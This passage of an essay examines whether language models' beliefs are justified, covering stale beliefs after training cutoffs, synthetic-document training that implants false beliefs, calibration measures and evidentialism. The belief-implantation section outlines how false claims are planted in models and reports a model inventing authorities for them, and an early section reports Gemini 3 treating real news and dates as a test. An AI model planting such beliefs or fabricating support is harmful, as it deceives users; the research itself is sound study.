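In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got early access to Google's Gemini 3 and told it that the year was 2025. The model's pre-training data ran only through 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accused him of trickery. VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause* reports that it dismissed his evidence as fake images and engineered search results. It accepted the date once it had access to live information. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes it as saying that it had "a massive case of temporal shock".

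Some caution was reasonable, because users do try to trick models and anyone can fake an image. But Gemini 3 had very little reason to conclude that it was still 2024. Karpathy was telling it that he was using it some time after its training data ended, which is true of anyone who uses a model.

Search results didn't always remove the problem. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user describes asking Gemini 3 in February 2026 who led the US Department of War. It found recent news and correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in the reasoning Google displays with the answer, it had described the news as resembling satire or an alternate reality. Asked another question, it took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as a further sign that it was being tested. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model treated a factual newsletter about 2025 as fiction while editing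 it.

The answer about Hegseth was true, and the search results gave the model propositional justification for it. But if the displayed reasoning is accurate, the model may not have believed its answer. It may have only supposed that the news was real to complete the task, as someone might answer questions about the plot of a novel. In that case, the model had no belief that could be doxastically justified. The displayed reasoning is a summary, so it is weak evidence about whether the model believed its answer.

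On 3 January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Wired asked several chatbots about it and reported their answers in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Claude also denied it at first, but qualified the denial with "as of my knowledge cutoff in January 2025". It then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events.

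The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024. Its training data could not have mentioned the capture whether or not it took place, so

*P*(no mention in the data | capture) / *P*(no mention in the data | no capture) = 1 / 1 = 1

The capture's absence from the training data was therefore no evidence that it hadn't happened. ChatGPT had some reason for doubt, since countries rarely capture one another's presidents, but that was reason to call the story surprising or unconfirmed, not to deny it. A day earlier, the same denial would have been true but no better supported, and probably nobody would have complained.

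Two days after the capture, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. From this, CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) argues that the problem was inconsistency in deciding when to search, not stale data. It calls this a product defect because the companies advertise up-to-date answers. The criticism is fair, but failing to search doesn't explain everything that went wrong, because a model that hasn't searched can still say that it doesn't know. Perplexity, an AI search service, instead told Wired that claims of the capture probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios".

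### Beliefs implanted by training

Outdated beliefs arise because the world changes after training. Researchers can also give a model false beliefs on purpose, by training it on documents that describe a world in which some false claim is true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deep such beliefs go. For each claim, their method has three steps:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background and consequences.
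2. Have a language model write 40,000 documents that fit this description, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, each about 500 tokens long.
3. Train the target model on these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

Slocum and colleagues used 24 false claims and, in most experiments, implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were about events after the model's training cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were about recent events before the cutoff, or were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most extreme, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

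They measured the depth of a belief in three ways. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use the higher figure in code for a smart oven and account for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Robustness is whether the belief survives challenges, such as telling the model that its training included something false, or having another model argue against the claim over four turns. The third measure is whether probes find that the model represents the claim as it represents true statements.

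Training on documents did well on all three measures, except for the most extreme claims. Prompting the model to accept a claim also changed how it carried out tasks, but the effect often collapsed when someone challenged the claim. Beliefs from training mostly survived such challenges, and some models tried to convince their opponent. Letting a reasoning model examine its belief for up to about 1,200 tokens made little difference. Results were mixed for the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

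Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true, but also most claims that came from a prompt. Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a harder test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims and trained probes to tell them apart. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed every one about events after the cutoff and three of the five about recent events before it. The model may still believe a claim that a probe identifies as false, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and a probe could detect traces of that.

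In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to get the same effect without retraining a model for every claim. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about thousands of false claims, with a tag before each document stating its claim. They put new claims in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without citing the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, this "belief rate" was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. In one response, the trained model invented authorities for a false claim and called the truth outdated.

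Challenges overturned these beliefs more often than beliefs from separate training on each claim. Sutradhar and Roger also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words. When the original model processed a false claim, the tool's output often included words such as "false" and "wrong". When the trained model did, those words were about as rare as they were for true claims. Even so, Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes. Another round of training, which rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, raised the belief rate further, but they acknowledge that it could have taught the model to keep quiet about the tag without changing what it believed.

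*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers must check an implanted belief with the same methods they would use for any other belief. The model could be role-playing someone who lives in the fictional world. The robustness tests make this less likely for the more plausible claims, since a model that is only role-playing should be able to stop when told to say what it really believes.

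### Whether a deceived model is justified

A person might learn from every textbook, newspaper and cookery teacher they encounter that cakes bake at 450°F. Their belief would be false, but they would have good grounds for it, just as Smith did when the company's president misinformed him. A model that has learned the same thing from 40,000 consistent documents seems to be in a similar position. The researchers know the claim is false, but an ex ante assessment depends on the evidence the model had.

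This is most convincing for the claim about Indonesia, which nothing in the model's earlier training contradicted. It is least convincing for the gravity claim, because the model had already learned from many texts that gravity follows an inverse square law. A model that accepts the new claim is ignoring most of its evidence, like Jones. Implanting worked best where accepting the claim was most reasonable, in that the more probability a model assigned to a claim before training, the more its later answers tended to agree with it.

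Other results suggest that the models weren't weighing evidence as a careful reader would. Slocum and colleagues attributed the claims in the documents to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody in particular, and found no clear difference in how strongly the model came to believe them. Making the documents more realistic also mattered much less than stating the claim clearly and consistently. A careful reader would trust a named laboratory more than an anonymous page, and would be suspicious of pages that still had blanks for names, as some of the early documents did. If a model would have believed the claim after reading almost any text that repeated it, the model may have propositional justification without doxastic justification.

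Robustness doesn't settle whether a belief is justified either. A belief in 450°F counts as deeper if it survives a good argument, but a justified believer would have to give the argument its proper weight. That weight depends on how strong the 40,000 documents are as evidence. They all came from one description, so they are little better than a single source, although the model may have had no way of knowing this. It is reasonable to say that the model's belief about Indonesia is justified, or at least blameless, and that its belief about gravity is not. Deceived believers are also a problem for theories that tie justification to reliability, because the process that misled them produced false beliefs.

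### When the verdict changes

An ex post assessment isn't necessarily final, because whoever decides what the truth is can be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Experts in each area supplied the problems and solutions, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers converted the answers to numbers that could be checked automatically and that an agent couldn't easily guess.

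At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several problems wrong. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Once the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case. With web search, its final score was 49 out of 50.

Unlike the mayor of Paris, the correct answers to these problems stayed the same while the evidence about them changed. The researchers were probably justified at first in thinking that Astra was wrong, since they had no particular reason to doubt the solutions, which came from experts in each area. That first verdict was a belief based on the evidence at the time, so we can assess it ex ante like any other. An agent that gave up its answer on learning that an expert disagreed might also have been justified, even though it would have exchanged a true belief for a false one.

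*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts regrade answers and found that some physics evaluations were also broken. Such checks tend to favour the model if they start from its apparent errors, because they can catch a wrong answer key that marked the model down but will miss cases where the model and the key give the same wrong answer.

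## Calibration as the test of justification

One failed forecast can't show that a forecaster was wrong to be 65% confident, but a long record can. If only 400 of 1,000 claims made with that confidence turn out to be true, the forecaster was too confident, even if nobody can say which claims they should have doubted. Testing calibration is therefore a way to judge beliefs by their truth without treating each false belief as a mistake. It also doesn't require knowing the believer's reasons, which makes it attractive for judging neural networks.

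In this section, a model's "credence" is the number researchers obtained for its degree of confidence, usually by asking the model. Keeling and Street doubted that such numbers are real credences. Readers who share that doubt can treat the results below as tests of the numbers only.

### Measuring calibration

Let *p* be the credence in a claim, and let *Y* be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A set of credences is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *v* that occurs in it,

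*P*(*Y* = 1 | *p* = *v*) = *v*

Of the claims held with a credence of 0.8, for example, 80 per cent should be true. The usual measure of the distance from this ideal is the expected calibration error, which Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, write as

ECE = *E*[ |*E*[*Y* | *p*] − *p*| ]

where *E* stands for an average. In practice, researchers sort claims into bins by confidence, such as 0.9 to 1. They find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of true claims, and then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins.

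The Brier score, which began as a way of grading weather forecasts, is the average squared distance between each credence and the truth. Lower scores are better. Suppose that *n*ⱼ of the *N* claims have the credence *b*ⱼ, that a share *r*ⱼ of those are true, and that *r̄* is the share of all the claims that are true. Then

Brier score = Σ (*n*ⱼ/*N*)(*b*ⱼ − *r*ⱼ)² − Σ (*n*ⱼ/*N*)(*r*ⱼ − *r̄*)² + *r̄*(1 − *r̄*)

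The first sum measures miscalibration. The second measures resolution, or how well the credences separate true claims from false ones. The last term depends only on the claims.

Suppose three forecasters assess the same 1,000 claims, half of which are true. The first has a credence of 0.5 in every claim. The second has a credence of 0.9 in 500 claims, of which 450 are true, and 0.1 in the other 500, of which 50 are true. The third sorts the claims in the same way but uses 0.99 and 0.01.

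| Credences | ECE | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0081 | 0.16 | 0.0981 |

The first two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but only the second can tell true claims from false ones. The third is overconfident but still has a much better Brier score than the first, so a good Brier score does not prove good calibration.

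### Why a credence should match a truth rate

In *What is justified credence?* (2018), Richard Pettigrew describes two people who are 90 per cent confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira has noticed that the day after a day like today is sunny about nine times in ten. Halim is confident only because he likes the sun. Aafira's credence seems justified and Halim's doesn't. Reliabilists would normally explain this difference by how often each person's method produces true beliefs, but a credence of 0.9 is neither true nor false, so they need another standard.

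Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, argues that the reliability of a process lies in its calibration, not in how close its credences come to the truth. Suppose a birdwatcher who sees a blue patch in a tree has a credence of 0.95 that it is a blue jay, and 95 per cent of such patches are blue jays. On seeing a red patch, the same birdwatcher has a credence of 0.7 that it is a cardinal, and 70 per cent of red patches are cardinals, since some are berries. Both credences seem fully justified. A timid birdwatcher sees the same blue patches but has a credence of only 0.6 in a blue jay. The timid credences are closer to the truth on average than the cardinal credences, with a Brier score of 0.17 against 0.21. But the timid birdwatcher could easily improve on 0.6, whereas someone who has seen only a red patch can't improve on 0.7.

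A process can also be calibrated by luck. Dunn imagines a professor who lies to every second student who asks a question. A student who happens always to ask right after someone who was lied to hears only true answers, even though the professor is an unreliable source. Dunn therefore judges a process by the credences it would produce in similar circumstances as well as those it did produce.

Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, adds a requirement about grounds, meaning the experiences, memories or other mental states on which someone bases a credence. On Tang's account, a credence of *x* in a proposition is justified if and only if:

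1. the believer bases it on a ground, and propositions believed on that kind of ground are true with a frequency of about *x*;
2. the believer has no fuller ground for which the frequency is different.

Someone who seems to see an elephant may meet the first condition with a high credence that an elephant is there, but they fail the second if they remember taking a drug that causes elephant hallucinations. In *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence*, Zhao (2022) objects that Tang's account doesn't properly explain how justification comes in degrees. This is a drawback for judging language models, because none of them is perfectly calibrated.

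Pettigrew argues that Dunn's and Tang's accounts, once tidied up, approve exactly the same credences, but that neither explains why anyone should want a credence to match a truth rate. His own explanation starts from accuracy. If a proposition has a probability *p* of being true given someone's ground, a credence of *x* has an expected Brier score of

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

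The expected score is lowest when *x* = *p*. If the ground is seeing a red patch, for example, a credence of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21, while 0.9 has one of 0.25. So anyone who measures accuracy by the Brier score and has only that ground should match the truth rate. The same holds for any continuous measure that is "strictly proper", meaning that someone who gives a proposition a probability of *p* always expects *p* itself to be the most accurate credence. Pettigrew assumes a measure of this kind, and the argument needs it. Dunn points out that if inaccuracy were simply the distance from the truth, someone with a credence of 0.7 would expect a higher one to be more accurate, and would end up at 1. Given a strictly proper measure, this is the best argument for calibration as a standard of justification, because it explains why matching a truth rate matters.

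Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, points out that all three accounts allow fully justified credences to break the rules of Bayesian coherence. Someone might have a credence of 0.6 in rain because it is cloudy, and a credence of 0.6 in no rain because it is June. Each could match the truth rate for its own ground, but they add up to 1.2. Tang's second condition deals with this case, since the two credences can't both match the rate for cloudy days in June. Beddor wants to keep both standards, because someone can be perfectly coherent and still have credences that don't track the world. His example is Ira, who has been certain from the start that the moon is made of green cheese and whose other credences all fit with this.

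### Why calibrated base models make errors

Early research suggested that language models did fairly well by this standard. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, as evidence that models' answers and internal activity carry information about whether their statements are accurate. Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's 2023 charts of GPT-4's performance on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options closely matched how often those options were correct before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards some outputs over others, but matched less closely afterwards.

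Pre-training encourages a kind of calibration. If a network gives a class of sentences more probability than its share of the training text, it can lower its loss by scaling that probability down, and training tends to do this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends this idea to meanings, predicting that a base model will be calibrated over groups of answers that mean the same thing, provided it can tell from the question which answers it is likely to give. The theory does not predict this for models after reinforcement learning, or for models that reason in writing first, since the latter may not be able to tell in advance which answer they will reach.

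Calibration of this kind doesn't prevent errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that it makes some errors unavoidable:

1. Consider the easier task of sorting sentences into valid ones and errors, when half the test sentences are valid and the rest are errors chosen at random. For one person's birthday, the errors are the 364 wrong dates.
2. Any language model can do this task. We count a sentence as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors.
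3. A model that rarely produces errors must give them little probability, so it must also be good at sorting. If |*V*| is the number of valid sentences, then

   error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

4. The quantity *δ* is a measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the sentences above the threshold with their actual share of the text. Pre-training keeps it small, for the reason just given.
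5. If facts follow no pattern and the training data omit them, the model can't sort sentences about them well. Its sorting error rate is then high, so its rate of producing errors must be high too.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data can be used to estimate how often new text would state facts the data left out, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the data contain 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else. By Turing's estimate, about 200 of another 1,000 statements from the same sources would concern people who had not appeared at all. A base model learns to state the birthdays of obscure people about as often as its training text does. For the people its data left out, it can only guess a date, and the lower bound on hallucination comes from these guesses, which are almost always wrong.

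The village organist is one of the 200. The theorem allows for the model getting her birthday right, because the model may have retained the date from the obituary. The number of people like her in the data indicates how many others are missing from it.

Kalai and colleagues stress that a model could avoid these errors. A program could answer the questions in its database and output "I don't know" to all others. It would not be calibrated in their sense, because it would produce that phrase far more often than people write it. But their *δ* compares a model's probabilities with the frequencies of sentences in text, whereas in theories of justified credence, calibration is a match between credences and how often claims are true. The program could be perfectly calibrated in the second sense about every claim it made. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a model with justified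 credences must invent birthdays.

Calibration is easy to achieve even when the date a network gives is invented. If the network gives each possible date a probability of 1/365, each date will be right about one time in 365. These credences are hard to fault. The problem arises when the software samples a date from them and the model presents it as the answer.

### Grading and overconfidence

Most tests reward a model for guessing such a date, since they give nothing for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found this kind of grading in nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and then deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

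*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9

The expected score is above zero only if *p* is above 0.9. Guessing a random birthday would score about −8.97 on average, so "I don't know" would be the better answer.

Pettigrew applies the same reasoning to outright belief. If a true belief has value *R* and a false one has value −*W*, believing a proposition is better than suspending judgement only when its probability is above *W*/(*R* + *W*). With *R* = 1 and *W* = 9, this is again 0.9. Pettigrew assumes that *W* is greater than *R*, which puts the threshold above one half. Ordinary benchmarks set *W* to zero, which makes the threshold zero, so a person who followed that rule would believe any answer that had some chance of being right.

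Right-or-wrong grading explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model could guess a birthday, state a confidence of 1/365 and lose no points, because the grading ignores stated confidence. For the same reason, the model gets no reward for stating its confidence accurately. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, cite evidence that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards worsens calibration. They also describe a study of short factual questions in which every model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy.

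Post-training can also improve calibration, depending on the reward. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used a model's own token-level confidence as the reward, which improved calibration on mathematical problems and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy.

### Measurements from 2026

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models' stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, with their accuracy. On clean inputs, GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence in these averaged 98.5, but only 82.9 per cent were correct. When the evidence was buried, it gave 118 such answers, with an average confidence of 98.4, and 81.4 per cent were correct. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean inputs and mildly overconfident on buried ones.

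If justification requires calibration, GPT-5.6-sol's credences on clean inputs were unjustified for its 102 correct answers as well as its 21 wrong ones, because it gave both with the same excessive confidence. A credence of about 0.83 in each answer, matching the fraction it got right, would have been justified by this standard, even for the wrong answers.

The gap was far larger in mathematical research. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 per cent chance of proving or disproving. The model then gave a probability of success for each. These probabilities averaged 0.617, but the model resolved 10.3 per cent of the conjectures. The expected calibration error was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351. A forecaster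 who gave every conjecture a probability of 0.103 would have had a Brier score of about 0.092.

This result still counts against the model's calibration despite how the model chose the conjectures, because a calibrated forecaster's predictions above 0.5 should come true as often as the forecaster expects. But the selection limits what we can conclude from the study, since the model may have judged the conjectures it rejected more accurately. The credences were also about the model's own future success, and a mathematician can be a good judge of which theorems are true while being a poor judge of which problems they will solve.

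*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found large differences between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. Within each generation, larger models scored better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Since the Brier score also reflects accuracy, these gains could come partly from answering more questions correctly rather than from better confidence estimates.

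On the same benchmark, high-performing models were underconfident about questions whose answers they could not have known. They tended to give 25 per cent confidence, which stood for "I don't know", although their guesses were right far more often than that. Whether a language model is overconfident therefore depends on the model and on what the questions are about.

### Calibrated but uninformative credences

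Someone who has a credence in every claim they consider and in its negation can guarantee perfect calibration by assigning 0.5 to all of them, since exactly half are true. Pettigrew takes this as a sign that calibration is too easy to achieve to be valuable in itself. Dunn accepts that such credences are perfectly reliable and compares them to the belief of someone who sees a tiger running towards them and concludes only that either there is a tiger or there isn't. That belief is certain to be true, but it is useless because it contains no information.

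Another of Dunn's examples involves 100 patients with swollen fingers, of whom 70 have a fracture. One method gives each patient a 0.7 probability of a fracture. A second method also considers pain. It gives 0.9 to the 50 patients in severe pain, of whom 45 have a fracture, and 0.5 to the other 50, of whom 25 have one. Both methods are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a resolution of 0 and the second has a resolution of 0.04. A doctor would choose the second, which Dunn says is more informative but no more reliable.

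This is a good answer when the doctor knows only about the swelling. It is less convincing when the doctor has noticed that the patient is in severe pain but keeps a credence of 0.7. Tang makes the same point with a weather forecaster who announces a 20 per cent chance of rain every day because it rains on one day in five, and never checks the latest data. The forecaster is calibrated, but their credence stops being justified once they have strong evidence of rain and ignore it. Dunn grants that a doctor who could use both methods would be more justified in using the second.

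A lack of resolution is therefore a failure of justification only if the believer could have done better. If GPT-5.6-sol had given every answer a confidence of 0.83, it would have been calibrated on those 123 questions, but whether that confidence would have been justified depends on what other evidence the network had. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 that was somewhat more active before wrong answers than before right ones. A model that had such a signal but stated the same confidence every time would be ignoring evidence, like the doctor who ignores the pain.

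A credence can also pass the calibration test when it has a bad basis. Suppose Halim moves to a town where nine days in ten are sunny. Because he loves the sun, he still has a credence of 0.9 each day that it will be sunny, and this now matches the truth rate. By Pettigrew's formula his credence is justified, unless we also require him to use everything else he has noticed about the weather. Yet he would have had the same credence in a town where it always rained. Most people would say Halim was lucky in his choice of town, which suggests that a justified credence must depend on evidence, not merely match a frequency.

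### Groups of claims and single beliefs

A calibration score describes a collection of credences, but a user usually wants to know about one answer. Suppose 90 per cent of the answers that a model gives with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Those answers might include the false claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The model could do badly on such popular misconceptions and make up for it on other questions, and the overall figure would not show this.

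*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) describes a predictor that seemed well calibrated on a set of answers about computer security but was miscalibrated on two groups within it. Among answers that the predictor had given a 70 to 80 per cent chance of being correct, the average prediction was 76.1 per cent and 74.7 per cent were correct. But when the language model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0 per cent were correct, compared with 90.6 per cent of the rest. The average prediction was about 76 per cent in both groups, so it was too high for the first and too low for the second, and these errors cancelled out in the overall figure.

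Multicalibration is a stricter standard that addresses this problem. It requires calibration within every group *g* in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap:

*P*(*Y* = 1 | *p* = *v*, the answer is in *g*) ≈ *v*

To achieve it, an algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level where a correction would help most. It replaces the prediction there with the share of answers that were correct, and repeats this until the remaining errors are small. In the computer-security example, this would lower the prediction to about 0.50 for one group and raise it to about 0.91 for the other.

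Fedorova and colleagues tested the method on the answers that Qwen3-8B, a small model, gave to four sets of questions. When they added groups based on the model's written reasoning to groups based on topic, the Brier score fell by a further 4.5 to 15.0 per cent. The method works even if the written reasoning misrepresents how the network reached its answer, as long as that reasoning is statistically related to the errors.

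This only partly answers the objection, because someone has to choose the groups, and nobody can list every popular misconception in advance. Finer groups help only up to a point. If every question had its own group, a perfectly multicalibrated predictor would have to give each settled factual claim a credence of 1 or 0, and only true beliefs would be justified. Tang faces the same difficulty with one-off facts. To judge a pupil's credence of 0.9 that Darwin was born in 1809, based on what her biology teacher said, he looks at how often the teacher is right about Darwin in general, not just about his birth year. The groups have to be narrow enough to reflect the believer's evidence but wide enough that a justified belief can be false, and choosing them is part of the problem of choosing a process type.

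Multicalibration corrects a separate predictor and leaves the language model unchanged, so it may improve the user's credence without improving the model's. A user who sees the corrected number may be justified in having a credence of 0.5 in the answer, even if the model's stated confidence was 0.95.

### Calibrated confidence and misleading wording

Users often don't see a model's confidence as a number. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that answers 100 trivia questions. It is 70 per cent confident in each of 50 answers, and 35 of those are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. But it words every answer as "The answer is X," so the wording gives users no sign that they will be wrong 30 per cent of the time if they trust these 50.

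DeVilling compares this to a doctor who is 60 per cent confident of a diagnosis and tells the patient, "You definitely have X." The doctor's confidence may be well calibrated across many patients, but the statement is irresponsible. DeVilling argues that post-training on human preferences causes the problem because raters prefer fluent, complete answers to hedged ones. DeVilling wants models to state a claim plainly only when confidence is above 90 per cent, qualify it when confidence is moderate, and put the uncertainty first when confidence is low.

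The doctor's case shows that calibration can't be the whole test of a good answer. The doctor's credence of 0.6 can still be justified, because it fits the doctor's evidence, but the doctor asserts more than that credence supports. Anyone who thinks that models have credences can therefore accept DeVilling's point and still judge those credences by their calibration. The point is more serious for people who, like DeVilling, think that models have no beliefs. They can assess only the answer, so on their view a confidence that the user never sees does nothing to justify the answer.

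Yeh and colleagues developed a way to match wording to confidence. Their system estimates how confident an answer will sound to readers, corrects that estimate using data on how often such answers are right, and finds hedging phrases that convey the corrected level. A language model then rewrites the answer with those phrases. Because readers disagree about how likely "probably" is, the system treats each phrase as conveying a range of probabilities. In tests on five open models, the method reduced calibration error by up to 58 per cent on the kinds of questions it was fitted to.

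Making a model's wording match its confidence keeps users from being misled only if that confidence is well calibrated. DeVilling's imaginary model has good credences but words them badly, so better wording would fix the problem. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence of 98.5 per cent was too high, so wording that conveyed it accurately would also have misled users.

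## Grounding in evidence as the test of justification

Halim's confidence that it will be sunny matches how often it is sunny in his new town, but it isn't based on anything he has learned about the weather there. Evidentialists would therefore call it unjustified, because they hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes W. K. Clifford's strict version of this view, that it is always wrong to believe anything "upon insufficient evidence".

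Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, hold that an attitude to a proposition is justified for a person at a time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time. Someone looking at a lawn in daylight is justified in believing that something green is in front of them. Nobody has evidence that the number of ducks in the world is even rather than odd, so everyone should suspend judgement about it. It doesn't matter how carefully the person gathered the evidence. Feldman and Conee discuss a conceited physicist who is so busy admiring his own talk that he misses a colleague's devastating objection. They think he may still be justified in believing his theory, because the objection isn't part of his evidence. A model that never ran the search that would have corrected it is in a similar position. ("Belief" again means at least a quasi-belief when it applies to a model.)

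### Believing for the right reason

A person can have good evidence and make no use of it. Feldman and Conee's example is Alfred, who is justified in believing one proposition, and in believing that if it is true then so is a second. He does believe the second, but only because he likes the sound of the sentence that expresses it. They say that his belief is justified but not "well-founded". A well-founded belief meets two conditions:

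1. It fits the evidence the person has.
2. The person holds it on the basis of evidence that supports it, and they have no fuller body of evidence that fails to support it.

Alfred has propositional justification but not doxastic justification. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Evidentialism and its Discontents* quotes a formula for doxastic justification, "propositional justification plus belief plus proper basing".

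Basing is the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. *Epistemic Reasons II* contrasts a belief held for a bad reason with beliefs held for no reason. Bobby thinks he will see an old friend again because he read it in a fortune cookie, while some of Jessie's beliefs popped into her head because of a brain lesion.

On most accounts of basing, a reason must cause the belief based on it, but some ways of causing a belief don't count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives an example from Alvin Plantinga. Someone sees Sylvia, gets flustered, spills hot tea and comes to believe that their leg hurts. Their belief that they saw Sylvia helped cause this one, but it isn't their reason for it. Kevin McCain's solution is to count only direct causes and to identify them by intervention. Roughly, a belief is based on a reason if changing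 that reason, while holding the other causes fixed, would change the belief. Researchers can seldom run this test on a person, but they can run a very similar one on a language model.

Alfred is an uncomfortable example for anyone who thinks that models have justified beliefs. Pre-training rewards a network for predicting how sentences continue, so a sceptic could say that every answer a model gives is like Alfred's belief, produced because of how the sentence sounds. This argument commits the redescription fallacy if it relies on the training objective alone, but it does raise the question of what evidence a model could have other than how a sentence sounds.

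### Training data as testimony

A model's evidence is sometimes easy to identify. Cappelen and Dever point out that if a user tells ChatGPT the colour of their car and then asks about it, the model's evidence is what the user said. Nobody in the conversation has told it that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, so it is natural to say that its evidence for that comes from the training data.

Cappelen and Dever think this is too simple. A network doesn't understand English when its training begins, so it can't yet be told anything in English. Models also know things that aren't stated in any training text, and they reject some of the claims in those texts.

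These objections work against treating each text as a separate piece of testimony, but they are weaker against the general idea. A network is ignorant of English only at the start of training, and Slocum and colleagues implanted their false claims in an already trained model. Children also learn their language and many of their first facts from the same people at the same time. People who rely on testimony still draw conclusions nobody told them and disbelieve some of what they hear.

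It is less clear whether training gives testimony the weight it deserves. Feldman and Conee say that children learn to trust their eyes partly through testimony, typically from people they have reason to trust. Pre-training uses the same loss for text from an atlas and text from an anonymous forum. Developers do some of the weighing when they filter the data, and a network could learn to treat sources differently if that helped it predict text. There is little evidence that networks learn to do this, and the named sources in Slocum and colleagues' documents made no clear difference. Models distinguish somewhat more among texts in the prompt, as *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found with suggestions from tools and users. But Kim and colleagues found that models responded inconsistently to evidence that conflicted with the correct answer.

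The model also no longer has the texts it was trained on, which is a problem because Feldman and Conee require a belief to rest on evidence the person has now. Most people can't remember where they learned that tigers are native to Asia, yet they seem justified in believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two explanations. The belief may still rest on the book or teacher it came from, although the person has forgotten the source. Or it may rest on the person's present feeling of being sure, together with their knowledge that such feelings have usually been right. On the first explanation, the model's answer "Ulaanbaatar" could rest on atlases it can't consult. The second requires the model to have something now that functions like the feeling of being sure.

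### A feel for what to say

Cappelen and Dever suggest, as a rough model, that ChatGPT believes things because it is disposed to say them, and that this disposition is also its evidence. They compare it to a feel for grammar. English speakers can tell at once that "Uranium slither quickly and under proper sufficiency or" is ungrammatical, even if they can't explain why. They acquired this ability through long exposure to English, and their judgments are good evidence. Similarly, a disposition that a model acquires through long exposure to text might serve as its evidence. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this could be a kind of perception, so that the model does look to see what the capital of Mongolia is, using a faculty that people don't have. They accept that differences between the model's training and the English speaker's might matter.

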